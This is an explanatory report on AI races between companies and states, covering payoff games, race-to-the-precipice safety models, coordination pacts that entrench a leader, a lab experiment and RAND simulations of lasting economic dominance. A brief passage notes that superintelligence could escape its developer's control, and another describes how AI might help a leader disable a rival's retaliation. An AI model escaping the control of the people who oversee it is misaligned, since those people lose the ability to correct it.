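# AI races and the use of coordination agreements to entrench a leader

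## What the race is, and what a coordination framework is

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states develop artificial intelligence as fast as possible, accepting extra risk to avoid falling behind. A coordination framework is any pact, treaty, shared standard or regulation by which those competitors jointly limit or monitor AI development. A competitor's position in the race affects which agreements it will sign, and those agreements then affect who stays ahead.

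American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, build the most capable models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba follow some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months and the smallest at four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Rankings can change within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China, so a pact among a handful of American firms would leave out most of the field.

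In this report, the leader is the actor with the most capable AI, and a follower is any actor behind it. The capability gap is the distance between them, measured in capability or in months of progress.

The US and Chinese governments both take part in the race. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan sets "dominance in this global race" as its main goal (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). The US also uses export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. ABC News reports that Chinese leaders want faster AI development and technological self-reliance, and also a global framework for governing AI.

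Competitors in an AI race seek revenue, influence over technical standards and military strength. The race is unusual because they could also gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing from four assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage. The third is that a nation's security depends on who controls it. The fourth is that some other actor is already racing or probably will. Without the second assumption, losing the race is a setback from which a follower may recover. Researchers disagree about how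 large and how lasting a first mover's advantage would be.

Coordination frameworks vary in strictness. The mildest set shared rules for safety testing or for monitoring dangerous capabilities, without capping capability. Pacing is stricter, because the parties slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up, though without stopping altogether. Several of the 2026 calls for a slowdown propose pacing. A moratorium stops a class of development outright. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains) until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable.

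### Two claims about agreements

One claim is that an actor expecting a decisive strategic advantage will defect from coordination, either by breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, or by refusing restraint while others accept it. An actor that thinks it will win sees an agreement as giving up an enormous prize, while one that thinks a rival might win fears that an agreement would expose it to subjugation. Vice President Vance expressed this fear when he warned that an American pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

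The other claim is that a leader can use coordination to keep its lead. If every party promises to stop or slow down, the follower is also promising to stop catching up. Such an agreement entrenches the leader, meaning that it makes the lead harder to overturn. This can happen even if the leader is sincere about safety.

A leader may refuse to sign, as in the first claim, or sign gladly, as in the second, depending on the terms on offer and how it expects the race to go. Both claims can therefore be true, though hardly of the same leader facing the same agreement at the same moment.

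Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader. A freeze that holds every laboratory at its present level preserves that gap for as long as the freeze lasts. A common ceiling, set at the level the leader has already reached, lets the follower keep advancing until the two reach parity, where no party is meaningfully ahead. A leader that expects rivals to catch up anyway has reason to favor the freeze, but one that expects its lead to widen into dominance has reason to reject both, unless it fears a catastrophe more than it values winning. The follower can accept the ceiling far more easily than the freeze.

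Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined both attitudes in a plan he published in June 2024. As described in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the United States would compete fiercely for "a healthy lead", use part of that lead for safety if necessary, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Restraint would therefore come late and on terms set by the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States gained its lead.

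### Two games and one payoff

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, gives a more exact way to ask whether restraint can last. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A game may have several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory identifies which outcomes are stable but does not predict which one the friends will end up in.

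Analyses of AI races usually start with the prisoner's dilemma. The table below uses numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. The first figure in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The type of game depends only on how each player's payoffs rank.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so racing is a dominant strategy for both. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side would do better by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep its word.

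Now change one payoff, the value each side places on mutual restraint, from 3 to 5.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game is called the stag hunt, or trust game. The first name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A side that expects the other to hold back now does best by holding back too, for a payoff of 5 rather than 4. A side that expects the other to race still does best by racing, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Mutual restraint is better for both sides, and the obstacle to reaching it is doubt about whether the other side will hold back.

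Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps. They first cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe. This change alone leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, since racing is still better than restraint whether the other side races (1 against 0) or holds back (4 against 3). A government can thus believe that a race is very dangerous and still choose to race. They then lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, since being first may not bring dominance, and raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The game is now a stag hunt because mutual restraint has a higher payoff than racing alone. These numbers illustrate the argument but cannot prove it. A reader who expects the winner to gain lasting dominance would put the payoff of racing alone at 6 or more,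 which restores the prisoner's dilemma, because each side then does better by racing even if the other holds back.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but still treat the race as a stag hunt, in which states should prefer mutual restraint even to a race they might win. They argue that a technology this powerful would also invite a preventive attack by rivals, could escape its developer's control, and would concentrate power dangerously inside the winning country. How convincing this is depends on whether governments come to see those dangers as threats to themselves, and several officials quoted in the American debate do not. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between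 an AI system's behaviour and human intentions.

In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B holding back. If the numbers in the second table are treated as real quantities, holding back earns A an average of 5*p*, and racing earns 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final figures, 3 for racing alone and 1 for racing together, the threshold falls to one third. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the more mutual restraint is worth compared with a mutual race, the less certain each side has to be that the other will hold back, so an agreement can survive imperfect verification.

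Verification, which is how parties check that others keep an agreement, changes only *p*, while enforcement changes the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would reduce the 4 in the first table to 2 and turn that prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It is unclear whether anyone could impose such a penalty on a great power, and Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states could shift the payoffs when survival is at stake.

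Both tables also treat A and B as equals, but a leader and a follower have unequal capabilities. The model in Roussel and colleagues lets the capability gap vary between two states. When the gap is small, both parties may race even if they expect the race to end in catastrophe. When it is wider, a leader that fears catastrophe may pause out of self-interest because it will probably win anyway, while the follower may refuse restraint because it has a small chance to overtake.

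### Firms under a state, states under nobody

Whether enforcement is available depends on who is racing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and between states. In the simulations, company races emerged especially where governments gave firms broad autonomy and ignored the risks.

A known remedy for a race between firms in one country is for the state to impose the same rule on all of them, so that no firm loses ground to a domestic rival by complying. The state can also punish a firm that cheats, and this legal punishment is the penalty in the first table.

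No authority stands above states, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy. Under anarchy, states can face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself threaten others and provoke countermeasures that leave everyone less secure. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma in 1978 both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, so anarchy alone does not determine which game states are in. But states must build their own verification and penalties. Repeated interaction can partly substitute for a higher authority, because players can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating, provided they are patient and can detect and punish cheating. If one side expects to win a race permanently, however, there is little opportunity for later punishment.

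In practice the two levels are linked. Opponents of regulation in the United States often point out that a rule binding every American laboratory does not bind DeepSeek. They use the international race, which no authority can regulate, as an argument against regulating the domestic race, which a government could. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on AI laws made by US states, the head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China".

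### Whether "race" is the right word

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, think the word "race" is misleading. A race has a finish line, as the race to the Moon did, but they see AI as a continuing accumulation of capabilities without one. Moving faster also doesn't reliably leave a rival behind, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that nobody can win in a lasting sense without conquering or permanently disabling the other side. They also call the metaphor self-fulfilling, because each country sees the other's acceleration as proof of hostile intent, and describe it as a "convenient alibi" for laboratories that neglect safety.

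Rendall and colleagues argue that self-interest motivates those who promote the idea of an AI race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they note how much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They also see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they take Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that even the United States has not raced consistently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar case in 2025, citing modest government investment, the movement of talent between laboratories and countries, and the many frontier models that anyone can download.

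This evidence weighs most against the idea that two states are sprinting for superintelligence. It is weaker on intentions, because Rendall and colleagues judge China only by what it says and does in public. A story can also be true even if a company benefits from it, and a leader that calls for a slowdown has interests of its own. There is little doubt that firms are competing. Arbel and Tokson themselves observe that the laboratories trade places on the leaderboards every month, but they deny that the race has a finish line or that the winner gets a durable prize. Racing, in the sense of trading safety for speed, requires neither; it is enough that the people in charge believe in the prize or believe that their rivals do.

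## How competition makes developers trade safety for speed

Competition makes AI development more dangerous mainly because safety takes time. The chips and researchers that a laboratory assigns to safety are not available to build the next model, and the laboratory earns nothing from a model while delaying its release for more tests. Rendall and colleagues hold that developing AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, which gives the least careful developer an advantage.

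The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced the same trade-off. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations made this look very unlikely, but the team was still worried when it carried out the first test in 1945. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to fear of a German one. Fear of a rival can lead developers to take such risks even when the rival is not close to succeeding. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

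Some precautions don't slow development. Stafford and colleagues accept that some design choices make a weapon both more effective and less dangerous to everyone, and claim only that effectiveness and safety conflict often enough to deserve study.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up under competition, and later authors still use its model as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

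A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with a gap of Δ between them, and suppose the leader has chosen safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower must make up the whole gap by cutting precautions, so its own safety level has to be slightly below *s* − Δ. Its payoff from overtaking is then about *s* − Δ, the probability that its hastily built AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Letting the leader win is at least as good when

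(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap Δ is at least *e*.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so a disaster has a 75% chance. The follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.05 to overtake, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.05. It gets the same payoff by conceding ((1 − 0.8) × 0.25), so it has nothing to gain from a further cut. Either doubling the gap to 0.4 or halving enmity to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster to 50%. The leader wins in each of these cases, but its safety level falls towards zero as the gap does.

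In this model, a binding agreement to take full precautions would quadruple both teams' payoffs. The leader would still win, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.25, and the follower would get 0.2 instead of 0.05. But the agreement would not last without enforcement, because the follower would have a reason to cheat. If the leader kept to the agreement, the follower could reduce its safety level to just under 0.8, win the race and collect a payoff of almost 0.8.

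Enmity in this model is the ratio of what a team loses when a rival wins safely to what it loses in a disaster. If teams came to see a disaster as ten times worse and nothing else changed, enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.08, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 could choose complete safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from a model of when to deploy AGI. In that model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines timing, so its size does not affect when players deploy. That reasoning is sound if a player faces the same catastrophe whoever moves first, but not if the player's own precautions change the odds of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) even find, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that a high enough risk can lead rivals to slow down by choice.

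### More teams, and knowing how far rivals have got

When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters, and it shrinks as the number of teams grows. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is one third for two teams and one sixth for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas at an enmity of 0.8. A higher *μ* means that skill matters more in the race and skimping on safety matters less.

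| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *μ* = 1** | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| **5 teams, *μ* = 1** | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| **2 teams, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| **5 teams, *μ* = 2** | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column of the table. An exception, not shown in the table, occurs when teams know only their own capability and when skill matters a great deal (a *μ* of about six at this level of enmity). In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

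Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own progress nor their rivals', which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know their rivals' progress as well as their own depends on *μ*. If teams know only their own progress, the winner is reckless when all the teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as *μ* rises. If they know everyone's progress, the winner is reckless when the second team is close behind, which becomes rare more slowly.

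Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced the strong assumption that the highest score always wins with a probability of winning that depends on the difference in scores and on a number *m*, the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, their results become those of Armstrong and colleagues. When *m* is low, the outcome depends mostly on luck and cutting safety does little to improve the chance of winning, so both sides stay careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a technology builds on a known approach, and low decisiveness where researchers are still searching for an idea that works.

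Decisiveness also affects whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race safer. Two states that learn how they compare may compete less if they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they are close. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. The warning against knowing too much therefore applies to races in which a small lead is nearly sure to win.

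Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases show how much beliefs about a rival can matter. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. The researchers chose one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

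This complicates verification, because inspectors who check compliance with an agreement also reveal how far each side has got. But Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual slowing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, so secrecy is a poor remedy for parties that want an agreement.

In another version of the model, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each side's own precautions only partly protect it. Frontier AI is probably closer to this version, since several laboratories train and test powerful systems at the same time.

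### Splitting the field among more firms

In the models so far, a team's capability comes from chance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total, a larger part of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

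A firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same number of firms. In a market with few firms, the extra resources can also support enough safety work to lower the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can help, and it would also benefit the firms already in the lead.

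*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory's spending on safety is fixed, but safety knowledge builds up every month, so a slower laboratory knows more about how to control each level of capability when it gets there. In the model, three racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

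The difference in risk arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its two rivals, and because each wants to reach the commercial prize first. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference to the contest for the prize, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. One laboratory slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only partially.

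The figures for the racing laboratories are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The calculation shows how much a common rule might be worth if the scenario is right. No strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed.

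### When a close race is the safer one

Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is most dangerous when the competitors are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same when both sides can see each other's capabilities, and the model by Roussel and colleagues gives a similar result. If this is right, a common ceiling that lets the follower catch up is risky. It stops the race while it holds, but if the agreement collapses, the race resumes between equals. A leader can use this to argue for keeping its lead, and the argument may be correct even though it serves the leader's interests.

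It depends, however, on a follower that gives up once it is far enough behind. In a draft they describe as preliminary, Stafford and colleagues model a follower that may gamble instead. Two states gain knowledge of a dangerous technology at a random pace. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's utility by *e*.

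A follower with only basic knowledge can compete only by deploying at the limit of what it understands. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system with a safety margin. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which runners who are level have a chance of winning honestly, runners who are hopelessly behind give up, and runners who are moderately behind can win only by cutting corners. A leader that sees a moderately trailing follower may also hurry, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

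Which state of the race is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a weaker version of the technology settles the race immediately. Suppose careful deployment carries a 1% risk of disaster.

- If the product is 0.02 or less, neither side takes any risk. A state that is level with its rival and waits has even odds of losing in the end, an expected cost of *e*/2, and deploying early would save too little of that cost to justify the 1%.
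- Above 0.02 and up to a higher threshold, the follower waits until it has caught up, and then both sides deploy. A close race is more dangerous here.
- Above that threshold the follower gambles while it is still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

The proof also requires, among other conditions, that deploying at the limit of one's knowledge is moderately risky. Stafford and colleagues report the same pattern in versions with more than two players and in versions where a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

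In this model, lowering enmity never increases the danger of a disaster, but some safety research can. At an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid deploying at the limit of their knowledge when doing so carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, and they always deploy at the limit when the risk is below about 17%. An advance that lowers the risk from just over 20% to just under 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because the states no longer hold back.

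The claim that a close race raises risk is most likely to hold when small leads are decisive, rivals care a good deal about who wins, and a follower that is well behind has no realistic chance. It fails if luck matters more than a small lead, if the rivals hardly mind losing to each other, or if a hostile follower is strong enough to win by gambling. Chinese laboratories some months behind the American leaders may be strong enough to try, so a longer American lead might make them either give up or become more reckless.

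### An experiment with human players

Models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act for a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end received a prize worth £2, but could lose all their earnings from the game in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe,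 multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. People in the 90% group played Unsafe as often as those in the 60% group, about 56% of the time (a standardised difference of 0.03, practically nothing). Their general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. A 10% group, added later, played Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups (standardised differences of 0.34 and 0.32).

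The findings about competition come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that participants were more likely to play Unsafe in the round after a rival did, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each additional step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. That result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each participant's first choice (p = 0.113). After playing Unsafe themselves, participants who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. In the simpler models that pool all situations, position has no clear effect. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the experimenters did not assign anyone to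 be behind and players fell behind partly through their own earlier choices.

A game like this can show that people often take a risk to win even when the risk falls on themselves, and that they tend to play more recklessly when a rival does. It cannot establish how much safety a laboratory or a government would give up, because the stakes were a few pounds, the race took minutes, and the players had no boards, regulators or voters to answer to. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. The loser kept their earnings however recklessly they had played, whereas a real AI catastrophe could harm the loser as much as the winner.

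## Whether being first gives a lasting advantage

The risk worth taking to win an AI race depends on how long the winner would stay ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a lead in AI would grow instead of shrink. Historically, leads have shrunk. In a shorter article with the same title, Sytsma notes that Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery despite efforts to protect it, and that American dominance in semiconductors eroded. A lead in AI would grow only if something widened the gap faster than rivals could close it.

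### What would make a lead grow

The fastest route to a lasting lead is AI that speeds up AI research. If a leader's systems help build their successors, better systems bring faster progress and the lead grows. Researchers call the extreme case an intelligence explosion. It requires each advance to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. To stay ahead, the leader must also keep rivals from copying most of the gain. Both conditions may fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that adding computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, and that followers can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's, a practice called distillation. More efficient algorithms could keep progress going, unless those also become harder to find.

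A leader can also build a lasting advantage more slowly, by earning more from AI, using the money to buy more chips, and learning from having more users. Its lead grows only if this spending improves its models faster than its hardware loses value and its know-how spreads.

Military or cyber superiority could settle the contest even while the economic gap was closing, because the leader could disable its rival. To do this, the leader would have to prevent nuclear retaliation and turn its AI into usable force before the rival caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might help prevent retaliation, for example by locating missiles and submarines or by directing very fast attacks on command systems. The leader's advantage in cyberspace would depend largely on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which nobody yet knows.

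A leader can also hold the follower back by denying it inputs, as the United States does with export controls on chips. The gap then grows only while the controls hold and the follower lacks a good substitute. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says Chinese laboratories got round the US controls by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and using distillation. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that argues for the controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest.

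China's own chips are improving unevenly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to rise from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

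### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it is a gap in resources, which the richer side may or may not be able to turn into military or political control.

The model has a leader and a follower, each either a country or a bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, hardware, and how widely they deploy AI. The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. The outcome after that depends on how strongly a gap in one area widens the gaps in the others.

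Let *a* be the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself. If *a* is −0.14 a year, imitation halves the gap in about five years. If *a* is positive, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion, better AI widens the gap and the two sides always diverge.

With a negative *a*, the sides can still diverge in two ways. In the *deployment flywheel*, wider use improves the AI (with strength β) and better AI leads to wider use (with strength ρ). If *c* is the rate at which the deployment gap shrinks by itself, the lead grows when

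βρ > *ac*.

Suppose the quality gap halves every five years and the deployment gap every four, so that *a* is −0.14 and *c* is about −0.17. Their product is 0.024, and a strength of 0.16 for both β and ρ is enough for their own product to exceed this. Sytsma draws both strengths from a range of 0 to 1, so most draws pass this test. But deployment that grows this way soon runs out of hardware, and the flywheel stalls.

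The *hardware moat* starts from that shortage. The leader invests its extra income in hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves its AI and raises its income again. If μ is the strength of reinvestment and *k* the rate at which the hardware gap shrinks by itself, the lead grows (when capital adjusts quickly) if

βμ > *a*(*k* + μ).

Sytsma scales μ so that 0.003 corresponds to investing 0.3% of GDP a year in AI infrastructure, roughly the worldwide level of cloud spending in late 2025, and 0.1 corresponds to a wartime effort of 10%. With *a* at −0.14 and *k* at −0.2, a hardware moat requires β to exceed 0.42 if investment is 5% of GDP. If investment is 0.3%, β must exceed 9, far beyond any value Sytsma considers plausible. The moat therefore depends on much more investment than in late 2025.

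### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and followed each run for 20 years. The runs cover each length of head start, with investment that responds either quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted a leader as extremely dominant if its income reached 100 times the follower's. To get there from an equal start over 20 years, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. The table adds up the results for all groups.

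| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The sides converge | 844 | 21% |
| The sides diverge, but the gap stays below 100-fold | 1,132 | 28% |
| The gap reaches 100-fold, with self-improving AI | 1,942 | 49% |
| The gap reaches 100-fold through the hardware moat | 80 | 2% |
| The gap reaches 100-fold through the deployment flywheel | 2 | under 0.1% |

In the runs that diverged without reaching the threshold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged, but it made divergence more extreme. The share of runs that reached the threshold rose from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment.

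The shorter *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports that dominance took a median of about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years by the other routes. A few runs with self-improving AI took only three years.

Half of the runs ended in extreme dominance, but that share is weak evidence of how likely dominance is, because it depends on the range chosen for *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight, or 2,500, had self-improving AI from the outset. Nearly 80% of those reached the threshold for extreme dominance. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged and only 82, about 5%, reached the threshold. The 5% figure is therefore the better starting point for a reader who doubts that AI will accelerate its own development enough to outpace imitation, and the figure of nearly 80% is better for one who expects it to. The upper limit of 0.50 is a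 rough estimate, which assumes among other things that a quarter of the speed-up in software research stays with the leader.

Sytsma then tested two responses by the follower, each starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of hardware. *Ecosystem containment* limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table covers the runs in which the gap reached 100-fold without a response, and gives the share in which each response kept it below that level for all 20 years.

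| | Weak response | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denial, self-improving AI** | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| **Containment, self-improving AI** | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| **Denial, other routes** | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| **Containment, other routes** | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Strong denial that failed to prevent dominance still delayed it, by about a year with self-improving AI and by about seven years otherwise. Acting earlier helped. Strong denial against self-improving AI succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force, although strong denial against the slower routes worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

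The responses do poorly against self-improving AI partly because they are mild. Even strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, while *a* can be as high as 0.50, so denial can stop the AI from reinforcing its own lead only where that effect was already weak. In the model, the follower never destroys a data centre. The model also leaves out third countries and alliances, and it assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that developers keep AI under control, and that catching up does not get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up did get easier, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead be very large but finite.

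### Why a small lead may not be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Dominance may depend on the size of the lead, whereas advocates of racing tend to assume that whoever first builds AI of a certain level can dominate everyone at the level below. A developer at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 and still have no decisive advantage over one at level 29.

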